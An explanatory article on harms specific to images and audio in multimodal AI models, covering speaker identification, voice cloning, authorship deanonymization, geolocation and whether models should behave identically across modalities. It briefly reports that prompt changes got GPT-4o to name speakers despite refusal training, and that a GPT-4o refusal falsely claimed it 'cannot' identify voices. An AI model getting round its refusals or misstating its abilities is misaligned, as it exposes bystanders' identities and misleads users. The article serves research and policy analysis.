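# Harms specific to images and audio in the policies of multimodal AI models

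## What images and speech give a model that text does not

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one form of information, such as text, images, audio or video. OpenAI's ChatGPT began as a text program and now accepts photographs and holds spoken conversations. Google's Gemini also does both. The companies behind such assistants publish rules about what their models may do, and they wrote the earliest rules for typed conversation. With photographs and recordings, a model could also name a stranger from a face, copy someone's voice or judge a speaker's mood from their tone, and some developers have written separate policies for these acts.

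Suppose a user puts the question "Who is this?" to an assistant on three occasions. On the first, the user types a sentence, "The last train has gone", and wants to know who said it. The model has five words to go on. Any number of people could have said them, and nothing in the letters points to one. (Words do sometimes identify their author. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on an earlier ChatGPT model, gives the example of a random person who says "four score and seven years ago": the model should answer Abraham Lincoln, whoever is speaking.)

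On the second occasion the user uploads a recording of a stranger speaking the same five words. The model also receives the pitch of the voice, the accent, the pace, a note of tiredness or annoyance, the echo of the station hall and perhaps a second person talking in the background. If its training data contained enough of this person's speech labelled with their name, the model may be able to name them from the voice alone. On the third occasion the user uploads a photograph of the stranger, without the sentence. The picture shows a face, a build, clothes, an apparent age and a place. It may also show a name badge, which the model can read like any other text.

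### How images and sound enter a language model

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A lookup table replaces each token with an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the model calculates the next token from the preceding embeddings. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that a speech waveform has no obvious division into tokens and no boundary between the linguistic content and the rest of the sound. A program that converts the waveform into numbers therefore tends to convert the voice along with the words, unless its designers take steps to remove the voice.

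The usual design has three parts. An encoder, which is a neural network with prior training on audio or images, turns the raw signal into a series of vectors (again, lists of numbers). An adapter, or projector, reshapes those vectors to the same length as the text embeddings. The language model then receives both kinds in one sequence. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Arora and colleagues use, the encoder turns a waveform X into H = Enc(X), and the adapter turns H into L′ vectors of dimension d′. A written prompt P of N′ tokens supplies another N′ vectors of dimension d′. The model takes in all L′ + N′ of them and computes the next token of its answer:

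t′ = Seq(Adp(Enc(X)), Emb(P))

Here Emb is the lookup table and Seq the language model. No transcript of the recording appears anywhere in the calculation.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how a current system processes sound and images. Software converts the sound to 16,000 samples a second and computes a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder condenses these measurements by a factor of 16, so each vector covers about 160 milliseconds and the language model receives a four-second remark as about 25 vectors. A second audio encoder processes multichannel recordings and detects cues to a sound source's direction, distance and movement. A vision encoder processes photographs and video frames.

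The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes the last step in a small open model. The input sequence contains a run of placeholders where the picture or recording belongs, and the adapted vectors replace them. The language model then processes a face or a voice with the same mechanisms it applies to words.

Designs differ in how much information about a speaker they preserve. Some encoders sort speech into "phonetic tokens", a limited set of units that resemble the basic sounds of a language. Arora and colleagues report that these reduce the information about who is speaking, and that using a larger set of units risks restoring it. "Audio codec tokens" come from compression software designed to rebuild the original recording faithfully, and they suit tasks where the speaker's identity has to be preserved. Many models that take speech as input and answer in text use neither kind and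 keep the continuous vectors. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses both continuous vectors, which preserve fine acoustic detail and the melody of speech, and discrete tokens, which are compact and convenient for generating sound. Because developers partly decide how much information about a voice reaches the model, they could also withhold audio features that a task does not need, as He, Qi and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*.

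### Cascaded pipelines and end-to-end audio models

A voice assistant can also give the language model only text. In a cascaded pipeline, a speech recognition program transcribes what the user says, the language model reads the transcript and writes an answer, and a speech synthesis program reads the answer aloud. Early versions of Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri and the first voice mode of ChatGPT all relied on transcription. An end-to-end audio model processes the sound itself, so it also receives information about the speaker's tone, accent and identity.

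Only text crosses from one stage of a cascade to the next. Emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) therefore cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue systems, explains. These features belong to what researchers call paralinguistic information, which is everything that speech carries beyond its words. A plain transcript of the stranger's recording would read "The last train has gone" and would leave out:

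- the pitch of the voice, along with its loudness and timbre, from which a listener might guess the speaker's age or sex;
- the accent, except where vocabulary or grammar gives a region away;
- emotion, in so far as tone and pauses convey it. Sarcasm is a common casualty, since the delivery may signal that the speaker means the opposite of the words;
- the number of speakers, because remarks by two people can run together into one text;
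- background sound, including music, traffic, laughter and the acoustics of the room.

A harm that depends on one of these features is specific to the modality, and it disappears when only the words remain.

In OpenAI's public demonstration of GPT-4o in May 2024, the model responded to the sound of a person breathing. Mark Chen, an OpenAI research head, asked it for help with his nerves, and it suggested deep breaths. When Chen hyperventilated, GPT-4o told him to slow down and added that he was not a vacuum cleaner, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024). Heavy breathing contains no words for a speech recognition program to transcribe, so the language model in a cascade would have had little or nothing to react to.

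Developers had several reasons for changing the design, and the first came from work on images. A cascade can also handle images, with one program writing a caption for the language model to read. But a caption such as "a man in a grey coat on a railway platform" leaves out most of the picture, and He and colleagues observe that verbal descriptions are rarely precise enough for ordinary visual tasks. Systems that project image features straight into the language model became the norm. Developers then extended this method to audio, partly because one architecture for all modalities is simpler to scale.

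According to Arora and colleagues, processing speech through a series of separate systems loses vocal cues, adds delay, and lets transcription errors compound in later steps. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) makes a similar case. OpenAI's earlier voice mode chained three models together and took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, whereas GPT-4o averaged 320 milliseconds, close to the pace of human conversation. In the earlier voice mode, GPT-4 also could not directly observe tone, multiple speakers or background noise, and it could not laugh, sing or express emotion in its replies.

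GPT-Live, the family of voice models that OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. Its predecessor waited for a separate detector to decide that the user had finished. GPT-Live can hand harder questions to a text-oriented model in the background while the conversation continues. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that a server still derives a written record from the continuous audio, because ChatGPT's conversation display and parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure work on separate messages. *Voice agents*, an OpenAI guide for software developers, still offers a cascade, or chained pipeline, alongside GPT-Live and a single speech-to-speech model.

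An end-to-end design gives the language model access to vocal information, but does not guarantee that the model will use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some speech models behave much like a cascade in practice. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) describes others that encode a speaker's style internally but base their answers on the words. Testing is therefore needed to determine how a particular model uses vocal information.

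### A spoken reply needs a voice

Unlike a written answer, a spoken one has a pitch, an accent and an apparent age, so someone has to choose whose voice, or what kind of voice, the model will use.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how one model's voice is set. The model has two main parts. A "Thinker" takes in the user's text, images and audio and writes the reply as text. A "Talker" then predicts codec tokens, which are compressed units of sound, and another network converts them into a waveform piece by piece, so that playback can begin before the reply is complete. The Talker has its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions separate from the conversation, which specifies the target voice. This prompt can contain a description in words or a stretch of encoded audio. Users can accept a preset voice chosen by the developer or supply a recording for the model to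 match. Matching a recording in this way is voice cloning, the generation of speech that sounds like a particular real person.

A model that speaks can also say the same sentence in many ways that would look identical on the page. The Talker adjusts its rhythm, loudness and emotion as the conversation develops, and users can ask for a different volume, speed or mood. In the GPT-4o demonstration, the model read a bedtime story with rising excitement and also used a robot voice.

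The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier version of the Qwen system that separates the words of a response from their sound. One prompt controls the style of the response and another the style of the audio, and a safety filter can inspect or change the text before the Talker speaks it. The filter can catch a dangerous instruction but has no access to the sound of the voice, so a developer who wants to control the voice needs another check.

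OpenAI has kept the choice of voice narrower. It restricted GPT-4o's speech to preset voices that it had created with voice actors. *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) announces nine predefined voices for ChatGPT and safeguards against imitating a real person. Image generation raises a related question about whose face a picture shows, but only when the picture includes a person, whereas a model needs a voice whenever it speaks.

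### Safeguards and biometric data

Developers use several methods to restrict what models do with faces and voices, and these methods also apply to text. The first is refusal training, in which a developer takes a model already trained on a very large body of data and trains it further on examples of desired behaviour, some of which show the model declining a request. OpenAI trained GPT-4o this way to refuse requests to name someone from their voice, while still answering questions about famous quotations.

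An output classifier is a separate program that examines what a model produces and can block it. OpenAI ran one during GPT-4o's speech generation to check that the voice matched the selected preset, and another over transcripts of the conversation to check the words.

Usage policies are the rules a company sets for its customers. They govern how people use a model, whereas training and classifiers act on the model and its output. OpenAI applies its general usage policies and terms of service to its GPT-Live models.

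A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for example, covers training data, safety tests with spoken prompts, red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and checks that run while a user is talking.

Many of the rules about faces and voices also use the term biometric data, which means measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can single that person out. Examples include fingerprints, face geometry (the shape of a face and the proportions between its features) and voiceprints (numerical profiles of the characteristics that distinguish one voice from another).

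Legal definitions vary in how they connect such measurements to ordinary photographs and recordings. He et al. quote three definitions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation refers to biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". California's privacy statute covers voice recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint, so it can apply to a recording before anyone has measured it. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of Illinois lists voiceprints and scans of face geometry and expressly excludes writing samples.

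## When a harm has no text equivalent

The harms a multimodal model can cause vary in how much they depend on the image or sound. A shared harm depends only on the content, so it is much the same in every modality. An amplified harm exists in text but may be stronger in speech or images. A modality-specific harm does not exist without the image or sound.

A reviewer can classify a case by replacing the recording with a plain transcript, or the photograph with a neutral written description, and asking whether the harm remains. If the harm is about as serious as before, it is shared with text. If the text version is harmful but milder, the sound or picture amplified the harm. If no harm remains, the harm is specific to the modality. The same test applies to speech or pictures that the model produces.

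### Applying the transcript check

Suppose a user asks aloud how to make a bomb, and the model answers aloud. A transcript of the answer lists the same materials and steps, and a reader can follow them at least as easily as a listener. The harm is the same in speech and text, so a developer can reuse much of its work on text. OpenAI converted its written safety tests into speech and found that GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 93% of the spoken tests and 95% of the written ones.

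OpenAI restricted erotic speech from GPT-4o because it may be more evocative than the same material in text, in which case speech would amplify the harm. An erotic story read aloud is still erotic in transcript, so some of the harm remains in writing. Measuring how much the voice adds would require comparing people who listened to the story with people who read it.

Naming a speaker gives a different result, because a transcript of the stranger's remark at the station does not identify anyone. He and colleagues used transcripts this way in an experiment on GPT-4o. They collected 150 clips of each of 12 public figures, gave the model the transcripts, and discarded every clip whose speaker it could name from the words. Consistent success on the remaining clips would be hard to explain unless the model was using the sound. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its exception for famous quotations,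 which also covers any recording whose content explicitly identifies the speaker.

A transcript also does not show when a model has copied someone's voice. During testing, GPT-4o in rare cases began speaking in a voice like the user's. OpenAI usually scored only the words of the model's spoken answers, but it had to evaluate the audio itself to test for voice cloning.

He and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, keeping the words fixed and changing the voice. They played GPT-4o the same sentence in 43 synthetic voices and asked whether the speaker should get a promotion. The model's advice favoured male voices, a difference the words could not explain, though the bias shrank or vanished in some versions of the test.

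The check's result depends on how one describes the harm. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to ask someone's mother for money, the transcript still contains a fraudulent request, so the fraud counts as amplified while the copying of the voice counts as modality-specific. The transcript must also contain only the spoken words, because a note such as "elderly man, Scottish accent" adds information about the voice. If someone says "Get home safely" in a menacing tone, the check would class the threat as modality-specific, even though people also make threats in writing.

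### Identifying and profiling people from their writing

Stylometry, the measurement of writing habits, can identify the author of a text longer than the stranger's five words, much as voice analysis can identify the speaker in a recording. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) groups the relevant features into vocabulary, syntax, readability, meaning and overall style. One such feature is the share of words that occur only once. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on the books of each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The method also supported R. P. Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

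Current models can identify an author from a writing sample without special training. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and it identified her as the author. She reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude also recognised her from a college application essay written 15 years earlier, though she concedes that its subject, competitive debating, may have helped. Claude failed with friends of hers who publish little under their own names. For one friend it guessed two other members of the same chat channel, and Piper suspects that people pick up verbal tics from their social circle. Tom Chivers replicated her result with a passage from his 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026). A published book is a weaker test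 because the model may have trained on it.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test that largely avoids this problem. It used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference that had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Each model received one review at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%.

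The same researchers collected recent comments from Reddit. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of them, and for 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts in the past year. On the public texts, when Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so a user could ignore the low-confidence answers and rely on the rest.

Accuracy depends heavily on exposure. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown. Extra reasoning helped most with writers rated between these extremes. For Reddit users Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort.

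A peer review reveals the reviewer's specialism and opinions as well as their style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of content in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities, removed the names and links, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers caution that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

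Identifying someone from the content of what they say is a harm that text and audio share, since a transcript preserves their job, home town and hobbies. Identifying someone from their writing style is closer to recognising a voice. Paraphrasing a text and testing whether the model can still name the author can separate the two, much as a transcript separates words from sound. Desai and colleagues found that rewording by an AI protects authors only partly, because clues in the content remain.

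Models can also infer traits from ordinary writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 520 Reddit profiles, averaging about 11 comments each. Its first guess was correct for 86% of locations, 78% of ages and 62.5% of incomes. The researchers had labelled the profiles themselves, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers, and the income figure is based on only 40 cases.

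GPT-4 still inferred 55% of locations after Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool, which deleted every place name it detected. Models rarely refused the task: Google's refused 10.7% of requests, Anthropic's 2.8% and Meta's none. Lermen and colleagues report that AutoProfiler, a later system of four cooperating agents, extracted personal attributes with 85% to 92% accuracy.

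Profiling is therefore a harm that text and audio share, if the harm is that someone learns a person's age or home town. But the model gets its evidence differently. A writer has to mention a telling detail, such as a hook turn, whereas a speaker's accent is audible whatever the subject.

Pastiche is the text analogue of voice cloning, and the evidence here is weaker. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that language models still struggled to imitate the implicit habits of everyday writers. The result predates the models Desai and colleagues tested, although a model that recognises a style well may still imitate it badly.

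### Why a photograph has no transcript

Speech contains words before anyone transcribes it. Two careful typists may differ over punctuation, hesitations or dialect spelling, but they will produce nearly the same text from the stranger's recording. He and colleagues note that separating the literal content from the rest is not always as straightforward with images. (Nor is it with other sounds. A cough or a gunshot needs a description, like a photograph.)

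The only text to copy from a photograph of the station is on any signs or name badges in view, so someone has to describe the rest. One person might write "a traveller on a railway platform". Another might write "a woman of about sixty in a headscarf, alone under a clock that reads 23:50". Both could be accurate, but only the longer description supports guesses about age and religion. The same trait inference could therefore seem shared or modality-specific, depending on who wrote the description.

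The right amount of detail also depends on the purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on an earlier model that accepted photographs, covers a trial of Be My AI, a tool that describes images for blind people. Testers repeatedly asked what people's faces looked like, including the faces of relatives who had died. A description that left out faces would be useless to them, even if it might pass a privacy test. OpenAI planned to let the tool describe people's features without naming anyone.

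Two of OpenAI's tests for GPT-4V illustrate the difference between pictures of words and pictures of things. In one, OpenAI turned written prompts into screenshots, which preserved every word. In the other, it replaced words with "image synonyms", such as a picture of a knife for the word "kill". Image synonyms are more ambiguous than screenshots, because a picture of a knife could just as easily refer to dinner.

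For a photograph, the check works best with several descriptions, none of which states the disputed conclusion. A test of whether naming a face is modality-specific, for example, would describe everything except the name. A description such as "brown eyes, narrow chin, a small scar" fits a great many people, and more adjectives will not narrow it down much. Naming an unknown face therefore counts as modality-specific under any reasonable description.

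It is less clear whether finding out where someone took a photograph has a text equivalent. The description "a row of houses in the rain" could fit dozens of countries, but if it also mentions a green postbox and road signs in English and Irish, a reader can place the scene in Ireland. The reasoning is the same as in the hook turn example, except that the clue is visible instead of written. Geolocation fits best under amplified harm, because a detailed enough description preserves some of the risk, while the photograph also contains clues that neither the photographer nor the person describing it noticed.

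Models have become better at working out where a photograph was taken. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V could in most cases identify nothing more precise than the city. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, could infer users' neighbourhoods or home addresses from their photographs, including selfies from private settings. *Not Where You Think* (2026) removed metadata, including any stored coordinates, from its test images and excluded famous landmarks and other obvious clues. Reasoning models could still locate ordinary images from their visual content. The paper proposes altering pictures before people share them, to hide location clues while keeping the pictures useful.

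A caption can remove the need to recognise a face. If a newspaper photograph is captioned "Maria Lopez waits for the last train", a model can repeat the name as it would from an article, and any description that includes the caption preserves the name. The model needs the face only if the user asks for something more, such as whether the caption is correct or whether a second, uncaptioned picture also shows Lopez. It would then have to compare faces, and a written description could not replace them.

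### Whether the difference is one of kind or degree

A critic could use these cases to argue that no harm is specific to images or audio, because each has at least a weak analogue in text. Naming an author resembles naming a speaker, profiling a Reddit user resembles guessing someone's age from their voice, and pastiche resembles voice cloning. The critic could add that the text versions may catch up as models improve. The analogue is already more than weak for authorship, where a model can name more than half of a conference's anonymous reviewers.

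Faces and voices might still deserve separate treatment because people reveal them involuntarily, use them to prove who they are, can hardly change them, and often appear in other people's photographs and recordings. Comparing faces and voices with writing style is a useful test of each reason.

The difference in permanence between writing and faces or voices is smaller than one might expect. Piper's college essay suggests that a writing style can remain recognisable for 15 years. A writer can ask an AI to rephrase a message before posting it, but paraphrasing is only a partial defence, and Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them. People cannot change their faces before going out in public, but software can disguise a voice, so the remaining difference is largely in how much effort a disguise takes.

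The argument from involuntary disclosure is weaker. He et al. argue that vocal information is hard to withhold because people can turn off a camera but cannot so easily avoid speaking. But nobody can write without a style either, and the friends whose messages Piper tested had presumably never decided to sound like one another.

Bystanders are a stronger example of a harm with no text equivalent. Photographs capture passers-by and recordings capture people talking nearby, whereas a document carries only its author's writing style. An employer who pastes an anonymous review into a chatbot to identify the reviewer is also targeting someone outside the conversation, but that person chose to write the review, while the stranger on the platform may only have walked past a camera.

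A model learns a person's writing style mainly from what that person has written, but it can learn their face or voice from pictures and recordings that other people posted. Someone who never writes online is therefore fairly safe from authorship identification, but that doesn't protect them from being identified by their face if friends tag them in photographs.

For now, people and institutions also accept faces and voices as proof of identity, while hardly anyone accepts prose style in the same way. Phones unlock when they detect their owner's face, some banks have accepted a voice as a password, and people trust a familiar voice on the telephone. The Illinois biometric law makes a similar distinction by excluding writing samples. This difference depends on trust, and it would shrink if people and institutions stopped relying on voices.

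Images and audio carry information that text doesn't, and no future model will recover the stranger's voice from five typed words. But the resulting harms mostly differ from those of text in degree, because text can also expose, profile or impersonate people, with varying success. A developer can still write a clear rule against naming people from their voices, but "text cannot do this" is no longer a good reason for it. Better reasons are protecting bystanders and the trust people place in faces and voices. Neither justifies leaving anonymous writers unprotected, and Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name them.

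## Why identical behaviour across modalities is the wrong target

A developer with a good set of rules for text could try to avoid writing new ones for faces and voices by requiring the model to behave the same way in every modality. To state this requirement exactly, split a spoken input into its content c, meaning the words, and its signal s, meaning everything else in the recording, such as the speaker's pitch and accent and the noise of the station hall. If f(c, s) is the model's response to the recording and f_text(c) is its response to the same words in writing, invariance across modalities requires that, for every c and s,

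f(c, s) = f_text(c)

Models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a strict comparison must use the probabilities of the possible responses. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) compares a model's predictions for each next token after a written text and after an equivalent sequence in another modality, such as a recording. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the divergence were zero at every step, the model would be just as likely to give any particular response to the recording as to the text.

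For a photograph, c is any writing in the picture or a written description of the scene, so the equation is only as precise as the description.

### Where consistency with text works

Requiring identical behaviour across modalities makes sense for harms that can arise in any of them. Someone who asks how to make a bomb should not get a more helpful answer by speaking the request or photographing a handwritten note than by typing it.

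GPT-4o came close to identical behaviour in text and audio when OpenAI converted its text safety tests to audio. Its system card reports scores of 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio for avoiding unsafe output, and 0.81 and 0.82 for not refusing harmless requests. The second measure matters because a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. An appendix to the card gives higher figures for avoiding unsafe output, 0.99 in text and 1.0 in audio. In both sets, the overall text and audio scores are within 0.02 of each other, and OpenAI concluded that its refusal training for text had carried over to audio.

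OpenAI had already used image synonyms to build both training data and tests for GPT-4V. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each written request for illicit advice, and OpenAI replaced each with a picture from the web. Human reviewers removed poor substitutions to keep the meaning the same, so the right response was still a refusal. After training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests.

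Models do not always behave the same way in speech as in text. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that process speech, presents the same harmful or sensitive requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. When users made no deliberate attempt to get round the safeguards, models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and Google's Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech. But when users asked Gemini-3-Pro to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers, it disclosed them in 24% of cases in text and 78% in clean speech. Here the written behaviour is better, so a developer would want the spoken behaviour to match it.

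Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, define a metric called cross-modal safety inconsistency, the relative loss of safety when a request is given as audio instead of text. They report about 31% for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Microsoft's Phi-4. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) likewise found that most of the models it tested were less safe with spoken instructions than with written ones, and that many behaved differently depending on the speaker's emotion.

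Other researchers train models directly for consistency. In *X-OPD* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a speech model generates its own answers to spoken prompts, and a text-based "teacher" model gives it feedback on every token. Instead of a separate teacher, *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's own answers to written prompts as the reference for its answers to spoken ones. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reviews several related methods. Most of this work aims to recover reasoning and knowledge that models lose when they switch from text to speech, but the same techniques could plausibly transfer refusals too.

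### Where text is a poor reference

Identical behaviour becomes a problem as a target when a user asks about the signal itself. Suppose the user uploads the stranger's recording from the station and asks "What accent is this?" The written counterpart is the same question with the transcript "The last train has gone". The right response from a text model is that the words do not reveal an accent, but that response is based on different evidence. A written prompt can convey the accent only if someone adds a note such as "Scottish accent", which gives away the answer.

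A training set converted from text will contain no examples of how to answer questions that arise only with images or audio. For GPT-4V, OpenAI produced training data on illicit advice by replacing words with pictures. But for ungrounded inference, such as guessing someone's personality from a photograph, it used examples that its red teamers had collected by experimenting with images.

Paired data may teach a model something about these questions, since a model that learns to protect people's privacy in writing could generalise to voices, but the evidence for this is discouraging. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni refused more than 91% of plainly harmful requests but only 0.26% of requests to infer sensitive attributes from a voice clip. GPT-4o-Audio refused 44.7% of the voice-clip requests, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o specifically to refuse some questions of this kind.

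Paired data can also train a model to ignore information it needs. If a model is trained on the same sentence in a hundred voices, always with the same target answer, it learns to disregard the voice. That is useful if the sentence is a question about arithmetic but harmful if the user wants help with pronunciation. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training already treats speech mainly as a way to recover the words. They infer this from the models' behaviour, since developers do not publish their safety training data.

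The sound of a reply has no written counterpart either. A spoken reply has both words and a voice, and the text model's answer is a reference only for the words. The same reply matches the written answer equally well in a preset voice or in a clone of the user's voice. OpenAI's red teamers also heard GPT-4o speak other languages with a non-native accent, which would not appear in a transcript. Research on consistency of output has the same limit. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the accuracy of a model's answers with speech output switched off and on, which compares only the words. To teach GPT-4o which voice to use, OpenAI had to put recordings of the chosen voice into the training examples.

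### When the voice should change the answer

Some signals are a good reason to answer differently. If a child asks a voice assistant how to use a power drill, most people would want it to suggest finding an adult. The same words sent to a text model carry no sign that a child is asking. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) points out that speech could help here, because text models have the same child-safety problem but lack the cue that would reduce it. Training a speech model to copy the text model's answer would lose this advantage.

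Wang and colleagues tested such cases with requests that are harmless on their own. In one, the speaker's voice changes from an adult's to a child's. In others, a speaker with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away, or someone asks for advice on a stigmatised diagnosis while other people talk nearby. The researchers gave every model a general reminder that the right answer might depend on the speaker, the delivery or the background. They counted a response as safe only if it mentioned the cue and then either declined or gave a warning.

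GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as if an adult had asked. The researchers also asked each model directly about the cue (for example, whether the speaker was a child or an adult) and ran a version in which a written note stated it. The results for Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest model overall, were:

| Cue | Identified the cue when asked | Responded safely to the sound | Responded safely to a written note |
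|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

Gemini-3-Pro could usually detect the child and identify the right response to one, but it often failed to do both together. With anger, by contrast, even a written note that the speaker was agitated produced a safe response in only a third of cases, so better detection alone would not fix the problem. These models have since had successors, so the rates may be out of date.

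The failure is at least partly a matter of training. *ParaBridge* (2026) describes a model trained to use such cues. When children asked about dangerous activities, the untrained version gave instructions, while the trained version suggested supervised alternatives. When someone asked how long an activity would take, the untrained version gave nearly the same estimate to a fearful speaker and an excited one. The trained version also reassured the fearful speaker and mentioned that they could opt out. These selected examples show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how reliable it is.

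A reasonable objection is that a model that adapts to a child's voice has to guess people's ages and will sometimes guess wrong. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's users are children and that it classifies 90% of children and 90% of adults correctly. Out of 1,000 users, it will flag 45 of the 50 children but also 95 of the 950 adults, so about two-thirds of the people it treats as children will be adults. Some of these adults will have high voices or speech impairments and will be treated as children every day.

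How much this matters depends on what the model does with its guess. An adult mistaken for a child loses very little by hearing "ask someone to help if you haven't used a drill before", but a refusal would leave them unable to use the assistant. The case for adapting is therefore strongest when the adjustment is mild and treating a child as an adult could injure someone. A model can respond to distress just as mildly, by asking whether the speaker is all right without announcing that they sound frightened. But even a mild adjustment violates the equation, because the response now depends on s.

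### Answering as if from a transcript

Questions about a speaker's voice have no text equivalent. The best defence of invariance is that the model should answer them as if it had only the transcript. Under this rule, the model should not reveal anything about the speaker that the words do not reveal.

The rule handles speaker identification well. The stranger's five words do not identify anyone, so the model gives no name. The rule also covers OpenAI's exception for famous quotations, because the words alone identify their author. It is short, and a developer can easily test it by running the transcript through a text model and comparing the answers.

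A developer can keep a model from using a speaker's voice by training an end-to-end model to ignore it, or by using a cascaded pipeline, which transcribes the speech and gives the model only the text. Where words are enough, as with an assistant that carries out spoken commands, He and colleagues favour the cascade. They base this on the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. A PDF reader, for example, should not have access to the microphone by default. Their experiments support the cascade, since simple changes to the prompt got GPT-4o to name speakers despite its refusal training, and a prompt cannot extract a voice from a model that has only a transcript.

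The rule works less well on questions about accents. A language learner may ask whether their French still sounds English, and a model that answers from the transcript has to say it cannot tell. OpenAI instead lets the model describe an accent in hedged terms. He and colleagues concede that a pronunciation tutor needs to process sounds, rhythm and intonation, and propose giving it only the audio features the lesson requires.

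The rule is harder still to apply to faces. A photograph has no transcript, and a description is what a blind user is asking for. By September 2023, Be My AI's 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI. Some wanted to know what they looked like in a picture, which a sighted person can learn from a mirror. The nearest visual equivalent of a cascade is software that blurs faces before the model receives the image, which was reportedly done with GPT-4V, according to He and colleagues. Blurring prevents the model from naming a stranger, but also from telling a blind woman whether her daughter is smiling. OpenAI left open whether blind users should get special consideration in decisions about identifying people and inferring their traits.

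The rule covers what the model may take from a recording, but not how the model's reply should sound or whose voice it should use.

The rule also creates an honesty problem, but only when the model receives the audio itself. If a user asks "Can you hear that I have a cold?", a model pretending to have only a transcript would have to deny that it can hear anything. He et al. quote a refusal by GPT-4o, "I'm sorry, I cannot detect the speaker from this audio clip." "Cannot" was misleading for at least some voices, because with other prompts the same model correctly named Donald Trump in every filtered clip for which it offered an answer.

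A more honest refusal from an audio model would be "I don't identify people from their voices", which states a policy and makes no claim about ability. But a text model asked to name the speaker of a transcript would truthfully say that it has no recording. The honest answers therefore differ between modalities even for speaker identification, where the transcript rule works best. A developer could keep the rule as a limit on what the model discloses, as long as the model doesn't claim to be reading text when it is processing sound.

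### Equal treatment across speakers

Giving up invariance across modalities doesn't mean accepting that a model may treat people differently because of how they sound. Equal treatment across speakers is a separate requirement:

f(c, s) = f(c, s′)

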